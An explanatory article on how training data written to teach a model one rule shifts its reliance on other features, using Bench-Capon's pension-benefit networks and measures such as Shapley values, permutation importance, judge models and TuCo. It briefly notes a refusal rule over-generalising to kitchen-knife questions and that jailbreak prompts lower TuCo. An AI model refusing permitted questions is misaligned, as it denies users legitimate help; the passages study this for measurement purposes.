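# How training data that teaches one rule changes what a model relies on elsewhere

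## What is rule-teaching data, and what could it change besides the rule?

Rule-teaching data is a set of training examples that people choose or write to teach a machine-learning model one rule, such as an age threshold, which requests to refuse, or what tone of voice to use. Training on these examples adjusts the same internal numbers that produce the model's other answers, so the model can also come to rely more or less on things that aren't part of the rule.

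In an early example from research on AI and law, Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained three neural networks to decide claims for an invented benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The networks got about 99% of test claims right, but two of them approved otherwise valid claims at almost any age, even though the benefit's six conditions included being of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man). Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on data in which each refused claim failed exactly one condition, and a sixth of the refused claims failed only the age condition. Those two networks' accuracy on the original test barely changed, but their output now depended on age.

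In a narrower version of that exercise, a developer would add only the refusals based on age. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, list twelve inputs that bear on a claim: age, sex, five yearly contribution records, whether the claimant is the patient's spouse, absence from the country, savings, whether the patient stays in the hospital, and the distance to it. Another 52 columns hold noise. After the extra training, the network might rely more on savings, or less on the contribution records, and its accuracy could be much the same either way. Accuracy would not show whether such a change had happened because, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) illustrates, classifiers that fit the same data about equally well can differ in how much they depend on a given input.

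### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds in examples, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Modern training measures the error with a loss function, a number that grows as the answers get worse, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in this procedure refers to a rule, so if the network wrongly approves a 40-year-old, the correction changes every weight that contributed to the approval, including weights that also carry information about savings or distance.

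Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Its developers then refine it, in a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "post-training". Fine-tuning is narrow when the data comes from a single task, topic or style, as much rule-teaching data for language models does.

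Full fine-tuning can move every weight. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer used to multiply its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, it now computes, up to a constant scale on the added term,

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those back to full width. Hu and colleagues set $B$ to zero at the start, so fine-tuning begins from the unchanged model. In the language model GPT-3, $W_0$ can be a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix with about 151 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ at $r = 2$ have 49,152 in total. Across the whole model, the share of weights trained can be as small as 0.01%.

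Training a small set of weights can still cause a large or poorly targeted change in what the model does. The added term acts on any $x$ with a component along the $r$ directions that $A$ picks out, whatever text $x$ came from. The update leaves the layer's output for $x$ unchanged only if $BAx = 0$.

### Features, concepts and shortcuts

A feature is a measurable property of the input, such as a column in a table or a word in a sentence. Reliance is how much a model's output depends on a given feature or concept. A crude way to test it is to change one feature, such as a claimant's savings, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. Attribution is more systematic. It gives each input feature a score for its share of one output. The scores might show that a refusal depended mostly on savings, a little on distance and hardly at all on age. SHAP is the most common method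 for computing these scores in this area of research.

A concept is a property that a model represents internally. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a layer's activation as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present in the input. The evidence better supports the modest claim that directions are an effective way to represent concepts than the strong claim that they are the best way to represent every concept.

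"Feature" can mean a property of the input, but people who study the insides of networks often use the word for these internal objects too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four things called features, from single neurons to components of circuits. Using "feature" only for the input and "concept" for the internal objects avoids most of the confusion.

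It is better for a model to rely on core features than on shortcuts. A core feature is linked to the correct answer, or label, wherever the model is used. A shortcut predicts the label in training but may fail to do so in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a model learns to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. Both shape and position separate the two classes, and nothing in the training pictures favours one over the other. A classifier that uses position fails when a star appears in a corner where only moons appeared in training.

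Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make the distinction exact. They split the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, write $y$ for the target, and require

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in use.}$$

The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part supplies, but only during training. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) allows for a worse case, in which a shortcut's link to the label reverses after training, so relying on it misleads the model. The term "coverage", also from that paper, means the set of shortcuts that the added training examples break. Real data usually contains several shortcuts, and the added examples usually break only some of them.

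### How data can carry a rule

The simplest way to make rule-teaching data is to choose which combinations of facts appear in it. Bench-Capon's second training set had the same columns and six conditions as the first, but different combinations of facts. Steging and colleagues describe such data as tailor-made. A dedicated test set can be built in a similar way, by making every case satisfy all the conditions except the same one, so that only that condition can decide the answer.

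Some rule-teaching data consists of minimally edited pairs. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) introduced a scheme in which people revise a document until a different label fits it. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) stress that people may make only the edits the new label requires, which keeps the pairs minimal. For example, they might change "superb" to "wooden" in a review's description of the acting and leave the rest alone. Alavi's edits instead keep the label and change a suspected shortcut, for instance by replacing the background of a photograph.

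Edited pairs can teach an unwanted lesson even when each edit is correct. Suppose the same review also called the plot gripping, and the editor left that word alone. "Gripping" now appears once under the positive label and once under the negative one, as an irrelevant word would. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues more generally that when editors never change a valid feature, the model cannot tell it from a spurious one.

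Developers often teach a language model a rule through demonstrations, which are written exchanges in which the assistant follows the rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, point out that demonstrations leave open several explanations for the assistant's behavior. Transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie are consistent with valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or only having an opinion about cheese.

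A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers can train a separate preference model on many such pairs and use its scores as rewards, which is how reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works. If the better answers also happen to be longer or to open with an apology, the pairs favour length and apologies too.

Prose can also teach rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) trains on generated documents about the constitution that sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The same rules can also be taught in several forms in turn. The training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) begins with documents that describe a set of rules, then moves on to question-and-answer demonstrations. In the final stage, another model judges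 each answer against the rules and gives a reward. This stage is a borderline case of rule-teaching data because the judge supplies the rules and the questions only provide occasions to apply them.

Data is one of four places where a rule can enter. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, name the other three as the model's structure, the learning algorithm and a check on the finished model's output. In the learning algorithm, the rule typically becomes an extra term in the loss. Training then looks for the function $f$ that minimises

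$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i).$$

Here $L$ penalises wrong answers, $R$ is a general-purpose regulariser that typically discourages needless complexity, and $L_k$ grows with each violation of the rule. The three $\lambda$ values weight these terms. For the pension age, $L_k$ could penalise the network for every under-age claimant it approves, without needing labelled claims. A suitable architecture could make such approvals impossible.

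Examples only imply the rule. The model has to infer it from claims that also include a savings figure and a distance, and it can learn to rely on whatever happens to vary with the rule. A loss term is more explicit, but it doesn't by itself stop the model's reliance on the other columns from changing, because the optimiser still adjusts all the weights together. Of the four routes, only the check on the output leaves the network's reliance unchanged.

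### Three senses of a model's priorities

People often describe the effect of training as a change in a model's "priorities". The word can mean reliance on inputs, for example how far a decision moves when the savings input changes. It can also mean the strength of an internal concept, which is the number that multiplies the concept's direction in the activations. Often it means a rate of behaviour, such as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The base rate is that rate before the training under study.

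These come apart easily. Consider a scoring rule simple enough to read by eye,

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

which approves a claim when $s$ is above zero. Raise the constant $b$ and the rule approves more claims, although the score depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly as before. Now leave $b$ alone, raise $w_1$ and lower $w_2$. With the right amounts the approval rate stays where it was, while the rule decides on quite different grounds and approves different people.

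A model's internal concepts can also change without changing its answers, because a concept affects the answer only if later layers use it. For example, fine-tuning could double the strength of a direction that represents danger without changing how often the model refuses, either because later layers don't use the extra signal or because another change cancels it. Fine-tuning could also leave the direction alone but alter the layers that use it, so that refusals rise while the concept looks unchanged. A change in one of these quantities is a good reason to measure the others, but it doesn't prove that they changed.

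### Collateral shift

Write $R_j(M)$ for the reliance of a model $M$ on some feature or concept $j$. The collateral shift in $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = R_j(M_{\text{after}}) - R_j(M_{\text{before}}), \qquad j \text{ outside the rule.}$$

For behaviour outside the rule, a rate replaces $R_j$. The subtraction is meaningful only if both terms use the same measure on the same test inputs.

Whether a change counts as a collateral shift depends on what the rule covers. The pension age differs between men and women, so a network that learns it should start responding to sex as part of the rule. A change in its reliance on savings would be a collateral shift. But Bench-Capon's actual second training set isolated all six conditions, each in its own share of the refusals. For that set, a change in reliance on savings is also part of what is being taught, and strictly speaking only the noise columns fall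 outside it. The boundary is even less clear with language models. If a developer teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and it then refuses a question about sharpening kitchen knives, the wording of the developer's policy determines whether that is a collateral shift or the rule itself, learned too broadly.

We also can't tell from the sign of $\Delta_j$ whether a change is an improvement. Greater reliance on savings helps if the network had been approving people with far too much capital. But if it was already handling savings correctly, it may start refusing claimants just under the £3,000 limit. Reliance might also shift from one noise column to another without changing accuracy. Even relying less on a shortcut can do harm. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes classes of image for which spurious features correct mistakes that the core features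 cause, and warns that completely removing the spurious features may have unintended consequences.

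## How can a change in reliance be measured?

The size of a collateral shift between two networks depends on how reliance is defined. For the pension network, a researcher could scramble the savings column and see how much the error grows, or raise one claimant's savings and see whether the decision changes. Some measures show a shift even when the part of the model that uses the feature hasn't changed.

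### Permutation importance

Permutation importance needs a trained model, labelled test cases and a loss function. The researcher shuffles one column, so that each claim gets another claimant's savings figure, and records how much the average loss rises. Write $\tilde{x}_j$ for the shuffled column and $x_{-j}$ for all the others. Then

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(\tilde{x}_j^{(i)}, x_{-j}^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big) - L\big(f(x^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

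A score near zero means that the model does about as well without the column's information.

Shuffling a feature's values can create impossible cases, such as a person who finished high school before being born. The training data contained nothing like these cases, so the model's outputs on them are close to arbitrary. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, using a regression model of Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning variable gave it an importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only about 84. When they allowed only replacement values that fitted the rest of the row, its importance fell to about 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

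The restricted version measures only what a column adds beyond the other columns. In a simulated example from the same paper, two features each keep a weight of 1 in the true formula, but their restricted importance falls from 0.167 when they are independent to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. So if the rule-teaching data has different correlations from the original data, scoring each model on its own training data could show a large shift even if both models use the features in the same way.

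### Shapley values

The scores that SHAP estimates are called Shapley values. Calculating one takes a model, a case to explain, and background data to stand in for features that the calculation treats as unknown. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ have the case's own values. With $p$ features in the set $N$, feature $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

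This is the average change in output from revealing feature $j$, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The values add up to the difference between this output and the average output. With 64 columns there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets $S$, which is why SHAP software usually relies on approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. To get one figure for a whole model, researchers usually average the absolute values over many cases:

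$$R_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|.$$

The calculation uses no labels, so a high value means only that the feature affects the output, possibly in the wrong way. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij) reports that SHAP gave high scores to features that a legal network was using incorrectly.

### Absolute and relative reliance

Suppose a model computes $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, where the two features are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value, so the mean absolute Shapley values are 2 and 1. Suppose training then cuts the first weight to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

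| Measure | Model | First feature | Second feature | Second feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value | before | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | after | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Permutation importance | before | 8 | 2 | 1/5 |
| Permutation importance | after | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

The model's absolute reliance on the second feature hasn't changed, but that feature's share of the total has doubled. A chart of shares would make it look as if training increased the model's use of the second feature, when it only reduced the model's use of the first.

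A report should also give the share, because a feature's effect on decisions can change while its absolute reliance stays the same. Suppose the model approves a case whenever $f$ is above zero. Before training, the sign of $x_1$ determines every decision, because $x_2$ is never large enough to overturn it. After training, the sign of $x_2$ determines every decision, even though the absolute reliance on $x_2$ is exactly the same.

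The permutation rows use squared error, and the labels follow the original formula both before and after retraining. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) notes that permutation importance for a linear model with standardised features reflects the squares of the weights, which exaggerates the gap between a large weight and a small one. That holds when the model fits the labels. The retrained model doesn't fit the original labels, and the second feature's share is 1/2. It would be 4/5 if the labels were changed to match the retrained model. Permutation importance therefore depends on both how much a model uses a feature and how well that use fits the labels.

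### Correlated features and interactions

When features are correlated, computing $v(S)$ requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. The marginal version draws their values from the background data without regard to the known features. The conditional version uses values that are likely given the known features.

Give the two features in the example a correlation of 0.8. The second feature's marginal Shapley value is still its weight times its value, so the mean absolute figure is 1 before and after training. Its conditional value works out as

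$$\phi_2 = w_2x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(w_1x_2 - w_2x_1),$$

which includes the first feature's weight. The mean absolute figure falls from 1.48 to 0.88 when training cuts $w_1$, even though $w_2$ is 1 throughout. The conditional version is not miscalculating anything: knowing $x_2$ really does tell you less about the output once $x_1$ matters less. But that is a fact about the model and the data together, and it is easy to misread as a change in how the model treats $x_2$.

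The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on records from 442 diabetes patients, and the model gave seven of its ten features a weight of zero. Conditional Shapley values still attributed part of the model's predictions to those seven features. Marginal Shapley values avoid this error but have the same weakness as shuffling. In the Boston house price model, Borgonovo and colleagues found a Shapley value of 448 for the tax rate of a house whose predicted price was 6.0, because the calculation used absurd combinations of features.

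Two features can also be strongly correlated in one part of the data but not overall. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, explained why a classifier had recognised as artificial a record of a 17-year-old who had left school by the eighth grade. Marginal values put most of the weight on age, while conditional values divided it almost evenly between age and education. The correlation between age and education is only 0.03 across the real data, but 0.54 among people aged 20 or under. A low overall correlation therefore does not guarantee that marginal and conditional values will agree on the cases a developer cares about.

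Correlation in the training data can also change the model itself. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on a rule that used only the first of two features. As the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 1, the second feature's importance rose from 0.16 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed at 100%. In a single decision tree, the second feature had no importance at any correlation.

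Methods also differ in how they treat interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how much of an interaction they assign to each feature. For a two-way interaction, a method that measures each feature alone assigns none of the effect to either feature, Shapley values assign half to each, and permutation importance assigns the whole effect to each. If rule-teaching data made a network respond to savings only in combination with age, the first method would show no shift in reliance on savings, Shapley values would show a moderate shift, and permutation importance would show a large one.

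Even methods that divide the whole effect among the features can give different splits. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Shapley values with integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline to the case. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1=5$, $x_2=1$, with a baseline of zero, the total effect is 216. Integrated gradients assign 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while Shapley values assign 170 and 46. Neither split is wrong, but a researcher who used one method before training and the other afterwards would measure a shift even if the model hadn't changed.

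### Dedicated test sets and controlled edits

Unlike attribution, a dedicated test set measures whether a model applies one condition correctly. To test the pension-age condition, Steging and colleagues generated claims that met the other five conditions, with 1,000 claims for each combination of sex and age, in five-year steps. Networks that scored 99.79% on a regular test set scored 63.24% on this one. Refusing every claim would have scored almost as high, at 57.5%, because that share of the claims was ineligible.

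To look for a collateral shift, a developer would build such a set for each condition outside the rule and run both models on every set. This works only for conditions that someone can write down, so it can't cover the noise columns. Overlapping conditions are also hard to isolate. In a second domain, Dutch tort law, Steging and colleagues had to restrict one fact in their test of whether an act was attributable to a person, because that fact also appeared in another condition.

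A controlled edit, such as raising one claimant's savings and nothing else, is more flexible because it needs no labels and works equally well on a noise column or a word in a prompt. But the result depends heavily on the starting cases. Raising the savings of a 40-year-old claimant should not change the decision, since the claim already fails on age. Changing a claimant's sex should matter only between the ages of 60 and 64, so a test on 80-year-olds would find no reliance on sex even in a network that has learned the rule perfectly.

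Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, used controlled edits both to teach rules and to test for them. Their model, Certo, takes a situation and the rules that govern it, then scores a menu of possible actions. It is accurate but slow when it processes each action together with the situation. A cacheable version encodes each action separately so that it can store and reuse the result. This conversion cut accuracy at choosing the action a rule required, out of 17, from 100% to 24%.

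They then trained the cacheable version on pairs of situations that differed in one clause. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past its deadline, and the edit moves the request from one side of the deadline to the other. On 150 new pairs, the share with both answers right rose from 30% to 98.7%. Counting pairs is stricter than counting answers because a model that ignored the deadline could still get half the answers right, but no complete pairs. The gain didn't clearly carry over to rules that people had written for real use, so sensitivity to edits in one style of text is weak evidence of sensitivity in another. On 36 short decisions using those rules, accuracy was 50% before and after the training, compared with 86% for the slower version that reads everything together.

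### Behaviour rates and judge models

To measure a rate such as refusals, researchers collect a language model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and a second language model, the judge, labels each one. Suppose the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judge detects a fraction $q_1$ of refusals, and it correctly clears a fraction $q_0$ of the other answers. The expected measured rate is

$$q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

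*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ on cases that people have also labelled, so that researchers can correct the raw rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the raw figures shrink any real difference between them to $q_0+q_1-1$ times its true size.

Judge errors that differ between the models are more dangerous. For example, a model might refuse 10% of harmless requests both before and after training, and the judge might catch 90% of those refusals. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the original model's helpful answers, but 15% of the new model's, because many of those open with a safety warning. The measured refusal rate then rises from 13.5% to 22.5%, although the true rate hasn't changed. This is a realistic risk because rule-teaching data often changes a model's tone. *Bias and Uncertainty in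 LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one calibration for several models needs a justification, and recommends reporting how the judge's quality differs between them. In practice, that means having people label a sample of answers from both models.

### TuCo: how much fine-tuning contributes to one response

The measures so far compare inputs with outputs. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, instead measure how much fine-tuning contributes inside the model while it processes a single prompt. Each layer of a language model adds an update to a running list of numbers, the hidden state. Let $h_l$ be the fine-tuned model's hidden state on entering layer $l$. Nuti and colleagues pass it through both the fine-tuned layer and the original one, then add up over all layers

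$$P = \sum_l f_l^{\text{orig}}(h_l), \qquad F = \sum_l \big[f_l^{\text{tuned}}(h_l) - f_l^{\text{orig}}(h_l)\big].$$

They use only the values at the prompt's last token, the piece of text from which the model predicts what comes next. The Tuning Contribution is

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{\lVert P\rVert_1+\lVert F\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. It lies between 0 and 1, and costs about as much as running the model twice. It also requires access to the weights of both models.

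Chat prompts resemble fine-tuning data more than ordinary web text does, so they should have a higher TuCo. In eight of nine open models, a randomly chosen chat prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen web passage at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, it did so 63% of the time. Nuti and colleagues also rescaled the fine-tuning term at every layer to see whether its size affects behaviour. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Prompts designed to get around refusals lowered TuCo, and in most of the models tested, successful ones tended to score lower than unsuccessful ones.

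TuCo can detect changes that a comparison of final states misses. When Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a growing list of refusals followed by a harmless question, the difference between the two models' final states at first shrank while TuCo rose. But TuCo adds the layers' contributions before taking their size, so if fine-tuning adds something in one layer and removes it in a later one, the two cancel. TuCo also measures only how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer, so a high value on a question about kitchen knives could result from a refusal policy, a new tone or the format of the training data. Identifying which concepts changed requires other tools, such as activation differences and sparse autoencoders.

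### What to compare the trained model with

A before-and-after difference includes the effect of the rule, but also the effects of the data's format, of additional training and of chance. To separate them, a developer can start from one model and train several copies. Some get the rule-teaching data. Others get a control dataset with the same layout, length and share of refusals, but in which the refusals follow no policy. A further group gets the same number of ordinary examples, which shows what more training does by itself. Each version needs several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, because some side effects fail to reappear on retraining. With $K$ seeds, the estimate of the shift due to the rule is

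$$\hat{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_j\big(M_k^{\text{rule}}\big) - R_j\big(M_k^{\text{control}}\big)\Big].$$

The starting model's own reliance cancels out of this formula. It is still worth reporting, since users will experience the total change.

As a control, Rajput and colleagues gave a second copy of their cacheable model the same number of training steps on unrelated data. On one type of rule that neither copy had trained on, accuracy was 43% at the start, 61% after the unrelated training and 100% after the rule training. Without the control, they would have credited the rule data with the whole gain, including the 18 points that unrelated training also produced. On another kind of question, the unrelated training cut accuracy from 51% to 27%.

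The study also includes a small test for collateral shift, in which the models match messages to the right category, a task unrelated to the rules. The rule-trained copy scored 3.3 points lower than the control, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7.7-point loss to a 1.3-point gain. This is compatible with no effect, but also with a loss that many developers would care about, so "no significant change" would be a poor summary on its own.

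A control should differ from the rule-teaching data in only one respect. In a later experiment, Rajput and colleagues replaced part of the synthetic training data with questions about real privacy policies, and accuracy on contract questions was 9.3 points below the control. They couldn't tell whether adding the new questions or removing the old examples caused the drop, so they proposed a third version that would only remove the old examples. They also found that some long documents had exceeded the input limit, which cut off the action the slower model was supposed to score. Only 29 of 67 harder questions fitted within the limit. The slower model got 66% of those right, compared with 33% of the full set, so missing text explained part of what looked like poor judgement.

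Measuring many outcomes produces false alarms. The pension data has 52 noise columns, and testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would give 2.6 false shifts on average if nothing had changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a shift in any one column counts only if its p-value is below about 0.001. This makes small but real shifts harder to detect. Choosing a few main outcomes before training reduces this problem because there are fewer tests to correct for. Any shifts in the other outcomes can be treated as tentative and checked on new seeds.

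Another control applies when the input states the rule, as it does for Certo. The paired edits change a fact, so a model could do well on them by learning that late requests are usually denied, without using the stated policy. A stricter test would keep the facts and the menu fixed and change only the policy, for instance so that late requests go to a supervisor. The test could also delete the policy or replace it with one from another case, which should lower the accuracy of a model that used the policy. Rajput and colleagues listed this test first among their future work and had not yet run it, so their 98.7% establishes that the model relies on the deadline, but not that it relies on the policy's rule about deadlines.

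## What changed when networks were taught the legal conditions they had missed?

Before retraining, Bench-Capon's networks had missed the distance condition as well as the age condition. Steging, Renooij and Verheij later repeated the experiment with modern software, larger datasets and many more runs. In both experiments, the networks got much better at the missed conditions after retraining. In the repeat, they probably also got better at the other four conditions. They lost some accuracy on ordinary claims when training data was scarce.

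### The conditions and the two datasets

A claim is valid only if it meets all six conditions. The table lists them from easiest to hardest for a neural network, as predicted in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later guide to the dataset. The last column gives the chance that a claim meets the condition if its values are drawn at random from the ranges that Steging and colleagues used.

| Condition | A claim passes if | Chance of passing at random |
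|---|---|---|
| Spouse | the claimant is the patient's spouse | 50% |
| Absence | the claimant is not absent from the UK | 50% |
| Savings | capital is below £3,000 | 30% |
| Contributions | the claimant paid at least four of the last five | 19% |
| Age and sex | a woman is at least 60, or a man at least 65 | 38% |
| Patient and distance | an in-patient's spouse lives under 50 miles away, or an out-patient's spouse 50 miles or more | 50% |

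The last condition is the hardest because neither of its columns predicts anything alone. Living near the hospital helps a claimant whose spouse is an in-patient but disqualifies one whose spouse is an out-patient. Together, the conditions use 12 columns, and 52 noise columns bring the total to 64.

Half the claims in each dataset are valid, and the datasets differ only in how the other half fail. In type A, the program divides the refused claims equally among the six conditions, makes each claim fail its assigned condition, and fills in the other columns at random. Most refused claims therefore fail several conditions, 4.1 on average. In type B, each refused claim fails exactly one condition.

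### Why four conditions are nearly enough

Bench-Capon calculated how accurate a network could be on type A claims without learning every condition. The calculation used 1,200 refused claims, 200 for each condition, and assumed that each of the other conditions also fails half the time. A network that checks only the spouse condition catches its 200 claims and half of the remaining 1,000, or 700. With a second condition it catches 1,000, with a third 1,125 and with a fourth 1,175. A network that checks these four conditions but ignores age and distance therefore makes 25 errors among 2,400 claims, an accuracy of about 98.95%.

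The real figure is even higher, because savings and contributions fail more than half the time. With the chances in the table, a claim built to fail on age or distance passes the four easier conditions with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.1875 \approx 0.014.$$

There are 400 such claims in a set of 2,400, so the network would misclassify only about six, and its accuracy would be about 99.8%. This also suggests why training doesn't fix the problem. Once a network has learned the four easier conditions, it gets only about six training claims wrong, and only about 117 even in a set of 50,000.

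The networks can learn both missed conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the noise columns, networks with one hidden layer trained on 50,000 type A claims scored 99.68% on the age-gender test and 97.75% on the patient-distance test. But which conditions get missed depends on more than the data. According to *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a program that learned logical rules from the benefit data left out the contributions condition entirely. Contributions was also the hardest condition for a method in which an expert explains the cases a program gets wrong. After six explanations, that program's only remaining flaw was a slightly inaccurate distance threshold.

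### Retraining on claims that fail one condition

Before retraining, Bench-Capon's networks with one and two hidden layers scored 72.25% and 76.67% on type B claims. After retraining on type B data, they scored 97.91% and 98.08%, with no loss on type A claims. A network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% during retraining.

The networks' new cut-offs were still wrong. Bench-Capon varied the age of an otherwise valid claimant and found that the networks accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50. The five-year difference was right, but both ages were fifteen years too low. Distance started to matter at about 40 miles instead of 50.

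Steging and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times with newly generated data. These are their average accuracies for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A claims | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 type B claims | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.4% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 type A claims | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
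| 50,000 type B claims | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The networks trained on 2,400 type A claims made practically no use of distance, since they scored close to the 50% that approving everyone would get on the patient-distance test. Twenty times as much type A data helped only a little. Type B data raised scores on both dedicated tests by about 35 points at the smaller size, and with 50,000 claims the age cut-offs moved to the correct 60 and 65.

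This training made the networks less accurate on type A claims. With 2,400 training claims, the error rate rose from about 1% to nearly 4%. With 50,000, it rose from 0.20% to 0.36%, which is a small increase in absolute terms but almost doubles the rate. The larger networks lost slightly more accuracy, 0.5 points with two hidden layers and 0.8 with three. Networks with three hidden layers were also erratic on the smaller type B set, averaging 74.57% on the patient-distance test with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. This is consistent with the trouble Bench-Capon had with the same design.

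### What happened to the other four conditions

Steging and colleagues built dedicated tests only for the two missed conditions, but their averages allow a rough estimate for the others. Let $a$ be the share of valid claims that a network approves, and $r_c$ the share of claims failing only condition $c$ that it refuses. Each condition accounts for a twelfth of the type B test, so

$$\text{accuracy on type B} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{12}\big(r_{\text{age}} + r_{\text{distance}} + r_{\text{spouse}} + r_{\text{absence}} + r_{\text{savings}} + r_{\text{contributions}}\big).$$

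The dedicated tests give $r_{\text{age}}$ and $r_{\text{distance}}$ for any value of $a$, and accuracy on type A claims limits how low $a$ can be. If each network approves valid claims at the same rate in every test, then the networks trained on 2,400 type A claims refused, on average, about 64% of claims that failed only one of the four easier conditions. After type B training, they refused between 85% and 93%. With 50,000 training claims, the refusal rate rose from about 78% to about 98%.

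So the networks hadn't fully learned the easier conditions either. Type A data hides this weakness because a claimant with too much capital usually fails another condition too. The improvement isn't strictly a collateral shift, because type B data teaches all six conditions.

The retrained networks probably lost accuracy on type A claims by refusing valid ones, since networks that became better at spotting a single failed condition are unlikely to have become worse at spotting four at once. Wrongly refusing a benefit and wrongly paying one are different mistakes, so it would be useful to report their rates separately.

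### How the SHAP values moved

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues computed average SHAP values for networks with one hidden layer, using 500 type A claims, and charted the 20 highest-scoring columns. For the networks trained on 2,400 type A claims, sex and patient type were not among the 20. Distance scored about as high as the noise columns, while most of the other relevant columns scored well above them.

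After training on 2,400 type B claims, the relevant columns stood out from the noise columns, with sex the weakest of them. Sex matters at only a few ages, so its low score is reasonable. Age also scored fairly low, which may be why these networks still made mistakes on the age-gender test. With 50,000 type B claims, the noise columns' scores fell and sex rose above them. Another explanation method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case at a time, did not contradict these results in the 120 cases that Steging and colleagues checked.

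This is some evidence that teaching the conditions also reduced reliance on irrelevant columns. The evidence is weaker for the four easier conditions (savings, contributions, absence and spouse), because the discussion doesn't report how far their scores moved.

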